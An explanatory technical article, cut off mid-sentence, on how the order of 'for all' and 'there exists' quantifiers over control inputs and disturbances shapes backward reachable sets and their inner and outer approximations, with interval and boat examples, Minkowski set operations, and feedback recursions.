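# Quantifier order in reachable sets with control inputs and disturbances, and what it means for inner approximations

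## Background: reachable sets when two inputs act on a system

Reachability analysis is the part of control theory that determines which states a system can reach, and from which states it can reach a given region. A state is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as the position, heading and speed of a car. A reachable set is the set of all states of either kind. Engineers compute reachable sets because they cover every case and so can serve as a proof, whereas simulation tests only a finite number of cases. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lists aircraft landing, aerial refuelling and quadrotor control among the applications.

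Many systems have an input that the controller cannot choose. A drone's controller sets the rotor speeds, but the wind pushes the drone too. Saying that the drone "can reach" its landing pad from some position might mean that it can do so in a helpful wind, or in every wind that the forecast allows. The commands could be fixed before take-off, or they could respond to each gust. These readings give different sets of starting positions, and papers have not consistently used different names for them.

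### A state, a control and a disturbance

Write x for the state. The control u is the input that the controller chooses, from a bounded set U. The disturbance w is the input that it does not choose, and w lies in a bounded set W. In discrete time the system moves in steps,

x⁺ = f(x, u, w),

where x⁺ is the state one step later. Yang and Ozay (2021), in *Scalable Zonotopic Under-approximation of Backward Reachable Sets for Uncertain Linear Systems*, treat the linear case x⁺ = Ax + Bu + Ew + K, in which the matrices A, B and E fix how strongly the old state, the control and the disturbance each affect the new state, and K is a constant offset.

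In continuous time, the state, control and disturbance determine the state's rate of change, ẋ = f(x, u, w). Each control is now a function of time, u(·), and so is each disturbance, w(·). Bansal and colleagues assume that f is bounded and varies smoothly enough that each starting state and pair of input functions produces exactly one trajectory. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (Wetzlinger and Althoff, 2025) covers the linear version, ẋ = Ax + Bu + Ew.

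A vehicle model from Goubault, Herath Mudiyanselage and Putot (2026), *Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control*, connects the two forms. The vehicle drives in the plane at speed 1 with heading θ. Its horizontal position changes at the rate cos θ + w, its vertical position at the rate sin θ, and its heading at the rate u. The controller chooses u between −0.01 and 0.01, and the disturbance w lies in the same range. Both inputs stay constant over a control period of 0.5, so solving the differential equation over that period gives a map from the old state and the two numbers u and w to the new state, which is the discrete form.

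The disturbance can represent wind, model error, or another agent. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, two aircraft share airspace. One pilot's input is the control and the other's is the disturbance, and the unsafe states are those in which the aircraft are within five miles of each other horizontally. Bansal and colleagues treat the second pilot as an adversary, though the pilot need not be hostile, because one of the possible disturbances will be the worst for the chosen control.

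W has no probabilities attached, so a gust that occurs once in a century counts as much as a daily breeze if both are in the set. *HJ reachability*, a course text from the University of Washington, warns that the result may be too conservative for this reason, and that a smaller W gives larger safe regions but less robustness.

### Forward and backward, goal and unsafe

The forward reachable set contains the states where trajectories from a given set of initial states can end. For example, if x⁺ = x + w, with the initial state x in [0, 1] and w in [−1, 1], the forward reachable set after one step is [−1, 2]. The backward reachable set contains the states from which trajectories can reach a target set T.

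Wetzlinger and Althoff note that, for a system without inputs, the backward reachable set of ẋ = f(x) is the forward reachable set of the time-reversed system ẋ = −f(x), started from the target. Yang and Ozay explain why time reversal fails when a control and a disturbance compete. In the usual forward problem, the control law is already part of the system, so only the environment chooses, picking the initial state and the disturbance. In the backward problem, two players pick the control and the disturbance in turn, so the computation includes a set subtraction that the forward computation does not have.

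If the target T is a goal, such as the landing pad, the engineer looks for the states from which the controller can steer the system into T despite the disturbance. If T is an unsafe region, such as a building, the engineer looks for the states from which the controller cannot keep the system out of T. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) sets up the unsafe case with a function ℓ that is zero or negative exactly on the failure set, typically the signed distance to its boundary. For a goal, the same framework reverses the roles of control and disturbance.

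Reach sets and reach tubes differ in timing. A reach set contains the states linked to the target at one fixed time, while a reach tube contains the states linked to it at some time within an interval. Suppose a train runs through a station after four minutes and is well beyond it after ten. Its starting point lies in the station's ten-minute backward reach tube, but not in its ten-minute backward reach set. An engineer who wants to rule out collisions needs the tube, because the ten-minute reach set can omit states that lead to a collision at minute four.

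### Approximating from inside and from outside

Exact reachable sets take a lot of computation. Hamilton-Jacobi methods find the set by solving a partial differential equation, usually on a grid over the state space. With 100 grid points per variable, the grid has a million points for three state variables and a trillion for six. Polyhedra (sets bounded by flat faces) allow exact computation for linear systems, but Yang and Ozay put the practical limit at about four state variables.

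Most methods for larger systems therefore compute an approximation with a guaranteed direction of error. An inner approximation of a set S is a computed set S⁻ that S contains. An outer approximation is a computed set S⁺ that contains S. Together they satisfy

S⁻ ⊆ S ⊆ S⁺.

Any state in S⁻ is also in S, and any state outside S⁺ is not in S. The two approximations do not determine whether a state in S⁺ but outside S⁻ is in S.

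Which approximation an engineer needs depends on whether the target is a goal or an unsafe set. For a goal, Wetzlinger and Althoff ask for an inner approximation, so that the controller can steer every state in the computed set into the target. An outer approximation would be dangerous because it may include states from which every control can fail. For an unsafe set, they want an outer approximation of the states that cannot avoid it. Extra states in this approximation reduce the room to manoeuvre, but omitting a state could lead to the loss of the vehicle.

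### "For all" and "there exists"

The definition of the exact set S uses two logical symbols, called quantifiers. The symbol ∀ means "for all", so "∀w ∈ W" introduces a condition that must hold for every disturbance in W. The symbol ∃ means "there exists", so "∃u ∈ U" introduces a condition that at least one control in U must satisfy. We read quantifiers from left to right, and a later choice may depend on an earlier one.

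Everyday English often leaves the order of quantifiers open. *Reading 01*, a note for computer science students, uses the sentence "Every student had their question answered by some TA" (teaching assistant). This can mean that each student got an answer from some assistant, not necessarily the same one (∀ student ∃ assistant), or that one assistant answered every student (∃ assistant ∀ student). If three assistants each helped a different ten of thirty students, the first reading is true and the second is false.

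The order of two quantifiers matters only when they differ. *The Order of Mixed Quantifiers*, a logic handout, explains that swapping two "for all"s or two "there exists"s doesn't change the claim. It also explains that an ∃∀ claim implies the corresponding ∀∃ claim, but not conversely.

Applied to a control system with target T, the two claims about a state x are

- ∃u∀w: some control u puts f(x, u, w) in T for every disturbance w;
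- ∀w∃u: for every disturbance w, some control u puts f(x, u, w) in T.

The order ∃u∀w requires one control that works for every disturbance in W, whereas ∀w∃u allows a different control for each disturbance, as if the disturbance were known before the control was chosen.

The condition ∃u∀w implies ∀w∃u. If a single control u* works for every disturbance, then for any disturbance w we can choose u = u*. Under ∀w∃u, the control may depend on w, but it does not have to.

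A formula from Goubault and colleagues shows why the converse fails. They observe that

∀x ∈ [−1, 1] ∃y ∈ [−1, 1]: x + y = 0

is true, because y = −x always lies in the interval. Swap the quantifiers and the claim becomes false, since no single y cancels every x. To read this as a control problem, let the system be x⁺ = x + u + w, with u and w both between −1 and 1, and let the target be the single point 0. Start at x = 0. If the controller knows w, it plays u = −w and lands on the target. If it must commit first, then w = 1 leads to u + 1 and w = −1 leads to u − 1. These two outcomes are 2 apart, so they cannot both be 0.

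The set of states that satisfy the ∃u∀w claim therefore lies inside the set of states that satisfy the ∀w∃u claim, and can be strictly smaller. Both sets belong to a larger family, since each input can take either quantifier.

Negation links goals to unsafe regions. Negating a quantified claim swaps ∀ and ∃, keeps the order of the variables, and negates the final condition. The negation of "some control keeps the state out of danger for every disturbance" is therefore "for every control, some disturbance brings the state into danger". The states for which this second claim holds form the unavoidable set, written ∀u∃w.

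### Adding and subtracting sets

For linear systems, two operations on sets turn quantifiers into geometry. The Minkowski sum of sets A and B, written A ⊕ B, contains every sum of a point of A and a point of B. With intervals,

[−2, 2] ⊕ [−1, 1] = [−3, 3].

The Minkowski difference A ⊖ B contains every point x for which the whole shifted set x + B lies inside A:

[−2, 2] ⊖ [−1, 1] = [−1, 1].

The point 1.5 is in A but not in the difference, because shifting B by 1.5 gives [0.5, 2.5], which extends past the right end of A. If B is wider than A, no shift of B fits inside A, and the difference is empty. The set of all differences a − b is a different set, which for these two intervals would be [−3, 3].

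A single input is enough to show the connection with quantifiers. Let x⁺ = x + w, with target T = [−2, 2] and disturbance set W = [−1, 1]. A state x lands in T for every disturbance exactly when x + W fits inside T, so these states form the set T ⊖ W = [−1, 1]. The states that land in T for at least one disturbance are the points t − w, with t in T and w in W. They form the set T ⊕ (−W) = [−3, 3], where −W is W with all signs reversed. So ∀ shrinks the target and ∃ enlarges it. Goubault and colleagues find that the quantifiers tend to affect the reachable set in the same way in their bounds for nonlinear functions.

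### Shields, and the set to approximate

Reachable sets also matter for controllers that learn by trial and error, since they may try a harmful action before learning to avoid it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed filtering the learner's actions through a shield, which allows only actions proved to keep the system safe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the example of a delivery drone flying among buildings in wind, where the shield either gives the learner a list of safe moves or replaces an unsafe move with a safe one. The safety proof relies on a set of safe states, and the definition of that set has its own quantifier order.

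Published definitions differ in quantifier order. Yang and Ozay define their one-step backward set by ∃u∀w. Li and Yin (2026) use the same order in *On the Computation of Backward Reachable Sets for Max-Plus Linear Systems*, where they require a control under which the next state lies in the target for all admissible disturbances. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) defines a "robust maximal reachable set" with the disturbance first and the control second, and adds rules about the information available to each. Wetzlinger and Althoff also use "maximal" for steering into a goal, but they put the control first.

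This ambiguity also affects inner approximations. A set that lies inside the ∃u∀w set also lies inside the ∀w∃u set, so using it as an inner approximation of the latter does no harm. The opposite substitution can make every state in the result wrong. In the system x⁺ = x + u + w with the point target 0, the ∀w∃u set is exactly {0} and the ∃u∀w set is empty. If a program returns {0}, its result is exact under the first order, but its only state is wrong under the second. This leaves open which of the two sets an inner approximation should approximate.

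## For every disturbance or for some disturbance: the sets defined by one choice each

Suppose that the controller chooses one control u from U, the disturbance takes one value w from W, and the system then moves once, to x⁺ = f(x, u, w). Each input can carry either quantifier and either can come first, which gives eight conditions on the state x. Since the order of two equal quantifiers makes no difference, two pairs of conditions merge and six remain. Each condition defines a backward set, which contains the states that satisfy it:

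- ∃u∃w: some control together with some disturbance takes the state into T;
- ∀w∃u: for every disturbance, some control takes the state into T;
- ∃u∀w: one control takes the state into T under every disturbance;
- ∀u∃w: for every control, some disturbance takes the state into T;
- ∃w∀u: one disturbance takes the state into T under every control;
- ∀u∀w: the state enters T whatever the two inputs are.

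Membership in the ∃u∃w set guarantees very little if T is a goal, because reaching T may depend on a helpful disturbance. The set is useful if T is unsafe, because no combination of control and disturbance leads into T from any state outside the set.

According to *Basics of Reachability Analysis*, an online chapter from Moscow State University, ∀w∃u guarantees arrival at a goal when the controller knows the disturbance in advance, and ∃u∀w guarantees it when the controller does not. A drone operator who weighs a parcel before take-off and adjusts the thrust can rely on ∀w∃u, but needs ∃u∀w against a gust that no sensor measures. In *Guaranteed approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems*, Goubault and Putot (2023) likewise use ∀w∃u for disturbances and parameter values that the controller knows and can compensate for, and ∃u∀w for classical robust control. Wetzlinger and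 Althoff put the control first because their controller fixes its input at the start of a time step, and the disturbance can then vary in any way until the step ends.

*Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* explains the general rule for discrete time. Both inputs may depend on the current state, but only the input quantified second may also depend on the value of the other. A cautious estimate of the safe states should quantify the disturbance second, so that it may depend on the control.

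The other three sets matter mostly when T is unsafe. From a state in the ∀u∃w set, the unavoidable set, a controller that commits first cannot rule out entering T. The ∃w∀u condition is stricter, since it requires a single disturbance for which every control leads to T, even one chosen with full knowledge of that disturbance. A car a metre from a wall at motorway speed is in the ∀u∀w set, because neither the brakes nor the wind can prevent the collision.

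### Inclusions among the six sets

If U and W each contain at least one value, the six sets form two chains:

∀u∀w ⊆ ∃u∀w ⊆ ∀w∃u ⊆ ∃u∃w,

∀u∀w ⊆ ∃w∀u ⊆ ∀u∃w ⊆ ∃u∃w.

The first inclusion in the first chain holds because if every control works against every disturbance, then any one control does. The middle inclusion holds because ∃u∀w implies ∀w∃u. The last holds because if some control succeeds for each disturbance, then any disturbance and its successful control form a pair that reaches T. The second chain follows by exchanging the roles of u and w.

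The middle sets of one chain need not lie inside those of the other. Let x⁺ = x + u + w on the real line, with T = [−1, 1]. If the control ranges over [−2, 2] and the disturbance is always 0, then ∃u∀w and ∀w∃u both equal [−3, 3], while ∃w∀u and ∀u∃w are both empty. If the two ranges are exchanged, the first two sets are empty and the last two equal [−3, 3]. The middle sets of the first chain grow with the range of the control, and those of the second grow with the range of the disturbance.

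### A worked example in the plane

A boat is trying to reach a mooring area. Its position x = (x₁, x₂), in metres east and north of the centre of the area, changes in one step to

x⁺ = x + u + w.

The mooring area T is the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1. The engines can shift the boat up to half a metre in each coordinate, so U = [−0.5, 0.5]². A current shifts it only north or south, up to half a metre, so W = {0} × [−0.5, 0.5].

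We can turn a quantified condition into set operations by applying the last quantifier to the target first and then working backward. For ∀w∃u, with w fixed, some u puts x + u + w in T exactly when x + w lies in T ⊕ (−U). This holds for every w exactly when x lies in (T ⊕ (−U)) ⊖ W. For ∃u∀w, with u fixed, x + u + w lies in T for every w exactly when x + u lies in T ⊖ W. Some u satisfies this exactly when x lies in (T ⊖ W) ⊕ (−U). Yang and Ozay use the ∃u∀w formula for their general linear system, with the matrices B and E applied to U and W. Wetzlinger and Althoff prove the corresponding formulas for linear differential equations.

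U and W in the example are symmetric about zero, so −U = U and −W = W, and we can drop the minus signs. The rest of the calculation uses the largest values of x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂ in each set. These measurements are 1, 1 and 1 for T; 0.5, 0.5 and 1 for U; and 0, 0.5 and 0.5 for W. The measurements add under a Minkowski sum. Wetzlinger and Althoff use the same fact in any direction and any dimension, calling the measurement the "support function". Subtracting B's measurement from the bound in each inequality that defines A gives the Minkowski difference A ⊖ B.

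Adding U to T gives an octagon with measurements 1.5, 1.5 and 2, and an area of 7 square metres. Subtracting W from the octagon gives the ∀w∃u set, with measurements 1.5, 1 and 1.5. The other order starts by subtracting W from the diamond. The diamond has only one kind of inequality, |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1, so the subtraction shrinks it in every direction by lowering the bound from 1 to 0.5. The smaller diamond extends only 0.5 to the east, although the current never pushes east or west. Adding U then gives a set with measurements 1, 1 and 1.5.

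The six sets are:

- ∃u∃w = (T ⊕ U) ⊕ W, the states with |x₁| ≤ 1.5, |x₂| ≤ 2 and |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 2.5, of area 10;
- ∀w∃u = (T ⊕ U) ⊖ W, the states with |x₂| ≤ 1 and |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1.5, of area 4;
- ∃u∀w = (T ⊖ W) ⊕ U, the same set with the extra condition |x₁| ≤ 1, of area 3.5;
- ∀u∃w = (T ⊕ W) ⊖ U, the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 0.5, of area 0.5;
- ∃w∀u = (T ⊖ U) ⊕ W, the line segment {0} × [−0.5, 0.5], of area 0;
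- ∀u∀w = (T ⊖ U) ⊖ W, which is empty.

The ∀w∃u and ∃u∀w sets differ by two triangles, one at the eastern end and one at the western end, each with an area of 0.25. The tip of the eastern triangle is the point (1.5, 0). From there the boat must use its full westward shift to reach x₁ = 1, where the mooring area has narrowed to the single point (1, 0). If the controller knows the current's push w₂ before choosing u, it can choose u = (−0.5, −w₂), which cancels the push and brings the boat to that point. If it doesn't know w₂, then whatever u₂ it picks, a push of half a metre in one of the two directions leaves the boat at least half a metre off the axis x₂ = 0, and therefore outside T.

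*Basics of Reachability Analysis* measures such failures by the distance to the target. A controller that sees w can limit the worst miss to max_w min_u of that distance, while one that doesn't see w can only limit it to min_u max_w. A state belongs to the corresponding set when the value is zero. At (1.5, 0) the first value is 0 and the second is about 0.35 metres, the distance from (1, 0.5) to the diamond. The max-min value never exceeds the min-max value, which also shows why the ∃u∀w set lies inside the ∀w∃u set. Daryin and Kurzhanski (2005), in *Nonlinear Control Synthesis Under Double Constraints*, speak of "max-min" and "min-max" solvability domains and prove the same inclusion for linear differential equations whose control is limited in both total use and size.

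The ∃u∀w and ∃u∃w sets differ much more, 3.5 against 10, and together they are useful when the disturbance is random. *Lagrangian Approximations for Stochastic Reachability of a Target Tube* (Gleason, Vinod and Oishi, 2018) uses them to bound the set of states from which a controller can succeed with at least a required probability. An ∃u∀w set bounds it from inside and an ∃u∃w set bounds it from outside, each with its own bounded set of disturbances.

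One step of the boat shows why this works. Suppose the current is uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5, and the boat must succeed with probability 0.6. A current between −0.3 and 0.3 has probability 0.6, so if one control works for every current in this range, the boat succeeds at least 60% of the time. The point (1.2, 0) meets this condition because a westward shift of 0.5 takes the boat to x₁ = 0.7, where the mooring area extends 0.3 metres to each side. The outer bound can use currents between −0.21 and 0.21, which have probability 0.42. If no control and no current in this range take the boat from a given state to T, the boat succeeds from there at most 58% of the time, so that state can be discarded. This outer bound is loose. For example, it includes (1.5, 0), where a current of exactly zero would let the boat in but the probability of success is zero.

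### When the order makes no difference

A controller that is stronger than the disturbance can still fail everywhere if it has to commit first. On the line, let x⁺ = x + u + w with T = [−1, 1], U = [−2, 2] and W = [−1.5, 1.5]. With the disturbance first,

(T ⊕ U) ⊖ W = [−3, 3] ⊖ [−1.5, 1.5] = [−1.5, 1.5].

When the control is chosen first, the calculation begins with T ⊖ W, which is empty because W has length 3 and T has length 2. The ∃u∀w set is therefore empty too. The control can shift the interval of possible outcomes x + u + W but can't shorten it.

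The ∀u∃w set in this example is [−0.5, 0.5], and the ∃w∀u set is empty. So at x = 0, whichever input is chosen second, the control or the disturbance, can put the state in T or keep it out.

Goubault and Putot note that requiring a system to reach an exact point under every disturbance is usually too strict, so they allow a small error in position. The interval example shows how sharply the answer can depend on such a tolerance. If we widen the target to [−h, h], the ∃u∀w set stays empty for every h from 1 up to just below 1.5. At h = 1.5 the disturbance interval fits the target exactly, so T ⊖ W becomes {0} and the ∃u∀w set jumps to [−2, 2]. The ∀w∃u set grows steadily from [−1.5, 1.5] at h = 1 to [−2, 2] at h = 1.5, where the two sets are equal.

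They are equal because the wider target is itself a sum, {0} ⊕ W. More generally, suppose that T = T′ ⊕ W for some set T′, and that T′, U and W are convex, compact and non-empty. (A convex set contains the straight segment between any two of its points. In this setting a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its boundary.) Yang and Ozay prove a cancellation rule for such sets: adding a set and then subtracting it returns the original, (X ⊕ Y) ⊖ Y = X. The ∃u∀w set is then

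(T′ ⊕ W ⊖ W) ⊕ (−U) = T′ ⊕ (−U),

with the operations in the first bracket taken from left to right. The ∀w∃u set is (T′ ⊕ W ⊕ (−U)) ⊖ W, and cancelling W gives T′ ⊕ (−U) again.

On the line, any interval T at least as long as W has this form, so for intervals the order matters only when the disturbance is too wide for the target. In the plane, W can fit inside T without T having this form. The current's range is a north–south segment one metre long, which fits inside the boat's diamond-shaped mooring area along the north–south axis. But subtracting W from the diamond and adding it back gives only the part with |x₁| ≤ 0.5. The eastern and western ends are too narrow to hold the segment, and the two triangles of the gap come from these ends. A rectangular mooring area with sides parallel to the axes and at least a metre from south to north would have no gap.

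The convexity of U also matters. Suppose an actuator has only the settings −1 and 1, and let T = W = [−1, 1], so that T = {0} ⊕ W. From x = 0, a controller that sees w can choose the setting of opposite sign and reach T. A controller that commits to a setting before seeing w fails if w equals that setting. The ∀w∃u set is the interval [−1, 1], but the ∃u∀w set contains only its two endpoints.

The condition T = T′ ⊕ W is sufficient but not necessary for the two orders to agree. If U contains only one control, for instance, they agree for every target, because knowing w cannot change the choice of control.

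### Complements: avoidable and unavoidable

Because negation swaps every quantifier, each of the six sets has a complement that the same six patterns describe, now with the aim of staying out of T:

| States that can reach or must reach T | All other states |
|---|---|
| ∃u∃w: some pair of inputs leads into T | ∀u∀w: every pair of inputs leads outside T |
| ∀w∃u: each disturbance has a control that leads into T | ∃w∀u: one disturbance leads outside T under every control |
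| ∃u∀w: one control leads into T under every disturbance | ∀u∃w: each control has a disturbance that leads outside T |
| ∀u∃w: each control has a disturbance that leads into T | ∃u∀w: one control leads outside T under every disturbance |
| ∃w∀u: one disturbance leads into T under every control | ∀w∃u: each disturbance has a control that leads outside T |
| ∀u∀w: every pair of inputs leads into T | ∃u∃w: some pair of inputs leads outside T |

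Safety analysis uses the fourth row most. It divides the states into those where T is unavoidable and those where one control can avoid it. Mitchell, in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, proves the version with a single input by the same negation. If an initial state lies outside the set of states that every input drives into the target within the allowed time, then some input keeps its trajectory out of the target for all of that time.

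Suppose the diamond T is a rock instead of a mooring area. The unavoidable set is the smaller diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 0.5. The point (0.6, 0) lies outside this set, and a boat there can stay safe by moving half a metre east, to x₁ = 1.1, because the current cannot push it back onto the rock. From (0.3, 0), which is inside the set, no move is safe. For example, if the boat goes north-east to (0.8, 0.5), a southward current of 0.5 pushes it onto the rock at (0.8, 0).

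A controller that sees the current can escape from (0.3, 0) by moving east and, if the current runs north or south, also moving in that direction. The fifth row of the table applies to this controller, and T is unavoidable only from the segment {0} × [−0.5, 0.5]. From (0, 0.3), for example, a southward current of 0.3 takes the boat to the centre of the rock, and no shift in U is large enough to move it off the rock.

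The rule also carries over to the set operations. Writing Aᶜ for the complement of A,

(A ⊖ B)ᶜ = Aᶜ ⊕ (−B),

because x fails to be in A ⊖ B exactly when some b in B puts x + b outside A. In principle an engineer could start from Tᶜ and compute the avoidable set directly. In practice Tᶜ is a plane with a hole in it, which is not convex, so it is easier to compute the unavoidable set from T and take the complement at the end.

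Complements reverse inclusions. If S⁻ ⊆ S ⊆ S⁺, then

(S⁺)ᶜ ⊆ Sᶜ ⊆ (S⁻)ᶜ,

so an inner approximation of the unavoidable set gives an outer approximation of the avoidable set, and an outer approximation gives an inner one. Kaynama, Maidens and colleagues (2012), in *Computing the Viability Kernel Using Maximal Reachable Sets*, use this duality to avoid treating the two sets separately. They work with the viability kernel, the set of states from which some input keeps the system within its constraints throughout, and, as for a goal, they accept only inner approximations of it.

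Suppose a program encloses the boat's unavoidable diamond in the square [−0.5, 0.5]². The state (0.4, 0.4) lies in the square, although the boat could avoid the rock from there. The analysis therefore wrongly classifies a safe state as unsafe, which is not dangerous. If the program instead returns the inner square [−0.25, 0.25]² and an engineer treats everything outside it as avoidable, the engineer will wrongly classify (0.3, 0.1) as safe. Its coordinates add up to 0.4, so it belongs to the unavoidable diamond.

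U and W need the same care when their exact shapes are uncertain or awkward to compute with. Enlarging the range of a variable under ∃ can only enlarge the resulting set, and enlarging the range of a variable under ∀ can only shrink it. Goubault and Putot use this to replace complicated ranges with boxes. For an inner approximation, the box for each ∃ variable must lie inside its range, and the box for each ∀ variable must contain its range. An outer approximation reverses both inclusions.

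An inner approximation of the ∃u∀w set for a goal therefore needs a U that is too small or a W that is too large, and so does an outer approximation of the ∀u∃w set for an unsafe target. If the boat's engines may deliver only 0.4 metres rather than 0.5, using the smaller figure reduces the set of states that surely reach the mooring area from 3.5 to 2.74 square metres. If the diamond is a rock instead, the smaller figure enlarges the unavoidable set from 0.5 to 0.96 square metres.

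## Plans fixed in advance, corrections and feedback

Suppose that the system moves N times instead of once. The controller chooses the controls u₀, …, u_{N−1}, the disturbance takes the values w₀, …, w_{N−1}, and the state must lie in the goal T after the last step. One quantifier for each player no longer describes the problem, because a control in the middle of the run can depend on some disturbances and not on others. Writing u(·) and w(·) for the whole sequences, the main possibilities are:

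- ∃u(·)∀w(·), a blind plan: the controller fixes all its controls at the start, and they must work for every sequence of disturbances;
- ∀w(·)∃u(·), foresight: the controller knows the whole sequence of disturbances before it chooses anything;
- ∃u₀∀w₀∃u₁∀w₁ … ∃u_{N−1}∀w_{N−1}, feedback: the controller chooses each control after seeing the effect of the earlier disturbances, but before the current one acts.

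A drone that replays a recorded list of rotor commands follows a blind plan, while one that measures its position after each gust and adjusts uses feedback. In the feedback chain, u₁ is to the right of w₀, so it may depend on w₀. The controller can measure the state x₁ instead of w₀, because x₁ contains everything about u₀ and w₀ that matters for the rest of the run.

The sets of states that satisfy the three conditions are nested:

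blind plan ⊆ feedback ⊆ foresight.

A feedback controller can carry out a plan fixed in advance by ignoring what it observes. A controller that knows the disturbances in advance can compute the controls that any feedback rule would produce against them and apply those. Daryin and Kurzhanski prove the same inclusions in continuous time for their linear systems with a limited control budget.

An inner approximation of the blind-plan set is therefore safe to use for a feedback controller, though it may omit many states from which that controller could succeed. This applies to the set defined by Wetzlinger and Althoff, who put ∃u(·)∀w(·) over entire input functions up to the final time. Their set contains the states from which a blind plan works. Over several control steps, a controller that can revise its plan may also succeed from other states.

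### The backward recursion

To compute the feedback set, start at the right-hand end of the chain. With N = 2, the last pair of quantifiers, ∃u₁∀w₁, picks out the states x₁ from which one control leads into T under every disturbance. Call the set of these states S₁. The first pair, ∃u₀∀w₀, then imposes the same condition on x₀, with S₁ in place of T. For N steps, begin with S = T and apply the rule

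S ← {x : ∃u ∈ U ∀w ∈ W, f(x, u, w) ∈ S}

N times.

Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, derived this recursion for systems of the form x⁺ = f(x, u) + g(w). They treat the disturbance as an adversary's move in a game of 2N + 1 moves. The adversary, "Nature", picks the initial state, then the controller picks u₀, Nature picks w₀, and so on, each knowing all earlier moves. Bertsekas and Rhodes credit certain aspects of the problem to H. S. Witsenhausen's work in the 1960s.

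At each backward step, Bertsekas and Rhodes first find the "effective target set", the points z for which z + g(w) lies in the current target for every w. They then find the "updated target set", the states from which some control brings f(x, u) into the effective set. For a linear system, these two operations are a Minkowski difference and a Minkowski sum. The calculation also yields the controller, which at each step can use any control that brings f(x, u) into the effective set. From a state outside the updated set, disturbances chosen in response to the controls can keep the system out of T at the final time.

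Bertsekas and Rhodes show that if the system is linear and the target is convex, the disturbance set need not be convex, because replacing it with its convex hull leaves the effective target set unchanged. If U is also convex, every set in the recursion is convex. If the state must also stay within given bounds, they intersect each updated set with the bounds for that time.

They apply the recursion to a pursuit, with the evader as the controller and the pursuer as Nature. Escape is certain from the states where the evader succeeds even when it moves first at every step. Capture is certain from the states where the evader fails even when it moves second at every step. Between these sets there is generally a region where neither outcome is certain and the order of the moves decides the outcome.

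Neither the blind-plan set nor the foresight set has such a recursion. *Basics of Reachability Analysis* points out that they lack the semigroup property, so we can't compute the set for a long horizon by computing it for the second half and using the result as the target for the first. A program that repeatedly applies the one-step ∃u∀w rule computes the feedback set, even though the controller chooses each input before seeing that step's disturbance.

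The recursion assumes that the controller measures the state exactly. For noisy measurements, Bertsekas and Rhodes give a condition that is sufficient but not necessary. An estimator produces an estimate of the state and an ellipsoid guaranteed to contain the estimation error. They shrink the target by this ellipsoid, again using a Minkowski difference, and require the estimate to stay in the smaller target. The estimate follows a linear system with a known disturbance range, so the same recursion applies to it. The condition can reject states from which some controller would succeed, because the error's true range may be smaller than the ellipsoid.

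### Correcting a plan on the way

A controller that observes the state only at isolated moments falls between one that follows a plan fixed in advance and one with full feedback. In *Reachability under uncertainty*, Kurzhanski and Varaiya (2002) study this case for continuous-time linear systems. Their controller revises its plan at each observation, and they call these revisions corrections.

Between two corrections the controller may know nothing about the coming disturbance, which gives a sequence of short blind plans, or it may know the disturbance up to the next correction, which gives a sequence of short forecasts. Kurzhanski and Varaiya call the two cases min-max and max-min. Write B_k for the set of states from which short blind plans with k corrections succeed, and P_k for the corresponding set with short forecasts. B₀ is then the blind-plan set and P₀ the foresight set. If we keep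 the existing correction times and add new ones, the inclusions derived in *Basics of Reachability Analysis* are

B₀ ⊆ B₁ ⊆ … ⊆ B_k ⊆ P_k ⊆ … ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀.

A correction helps a controller that plans without knowing the disturbance, because it reveals where the disturbance has taken the system. It makes the task harder for a controller that has a forecast of the disturbance, because each forecast now ends at the next correction instead of at the final time. Kurzhanski and Varaiya show that both kinds of reachable set approach the feedback set as the number of corrections tends to infinity.

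In discrete time, at most N − 1 corrections are possible, because every step then has its own plan. With N − 1 corrections, B_{N−1} is the feedback set from the recursion. P_{N−1} corresponds to the quantifier order ∀w₀∃u₀∀w₁∃u₁ …, in which the controller knows the present disturbance but no later one. P_{N−1} can still be larger than B_{N−1}.

In continuous time the two limits agree for linear systems with convex, compact sets if the target is large enough for the min-max set to be non-empty just before the final time. A point target shows why this condition matters. Let ẋ = u + w for one unit of time, with u in [−2, 2], w in [−1.5, 1.5] and T = {0}. Divide the time into n equal pieces. In the last piece the disturbance can shift the state by up to 1.5/n either way, so no blind plan for that piece is certain to reach 0, and the min-max set is empty for every n. With a forecast for each piece,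 the controller can cancel the disturbance and still move the state by up to 0.5/n either way, so the max-min set is [−0.5, 0.5] for every n. If we widen the target to [−0.1, 0.1], both sets equal [−0.6, 0.6] for n ≥ 15.

This kind of repeated set addition and subtraction goes back to L. S. Pontryagin's 1967 work on linear differential games. Daryin and Kurzhanski call the common limit the alternated integral. They prove that the limits agree when every intermediate set contains a ball whose radius stays above a fixed minimum as the pieces become shorter. This condition fails when the target is a single point.

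### The boat with n − 1 corrections

The boat from the one-step example now moves for one time unit at the rate ẋ = u + w, with the same ranges U = [−0.5, 0.5]² and W = {0} × [−0.5, 0.5]. It must end in the mooring area |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1. The controller sees the boat's position at the start of each of n equal time intervals. This allows n − 1 corrections, so n = 1 is the blind plan.

During one piece the engines can shift the boat by any vector in (1/n)U, and the current by any vector in (1/n)W. The backward recursion is therefore

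S ← (S ⊖ (1/n)W) ⊕ (1/n)U.

Let h = 1/(2n), the furthest that either input can shift the boat along one axis during a piece. The first subtraction lowers the diamond's bound from 1 to 1 − h. Adding a square of half-width h then gives the set |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1, |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1 + h. After k pieces the set is

|x₁| ≤ 1 + (k − 1)h, |x₂| ≤ 1, |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1 + kh.

For the next piece, subtracting (1/n)W lowers the second and third bounds by h and leaves the first unchanged, and the set still touches all three bounds. Adding (1/n)U then raises the three bounds by h, h and 2h. The result is the same formula with k + 1 in place of k.

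Setting k = n gives |x₂| ≤ 1 and |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1.5, the two conditions for the foresight set, together with

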